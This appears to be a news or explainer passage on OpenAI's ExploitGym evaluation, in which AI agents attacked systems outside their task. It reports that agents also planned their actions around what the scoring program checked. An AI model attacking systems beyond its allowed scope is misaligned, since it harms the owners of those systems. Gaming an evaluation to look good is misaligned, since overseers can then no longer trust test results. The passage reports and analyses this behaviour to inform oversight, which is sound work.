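### Behaviour in tests and in real use

The break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI argues that its products are much safer. It built an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The same weights can evidently behave very differently in a different set-up.

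A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are very many agents. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 1% of test runs, and in 0.01% of runs with the product's safeguards. A company running 10,000 copies, each doing one such task a day, should expect about one attack a day. An agent paying invoices has far less reason to attack anything than one given an impossible hacking task, so the real rate would presumably be much lower, but a test on hacking tasks cannot measure it.

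The ExploitGym agents also adapted to their test. They had read about how it worked and planned their actions around what they expected the scoring program to check. A good result in such a test may mean only that the model correctly predicted what the testers were looking for.

Some malware stays quiet in a sandbox, but the ExploitGym agents probably behaved worse in the test than they would have in a product. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that real use is always more dangerous than the test, or always safer.
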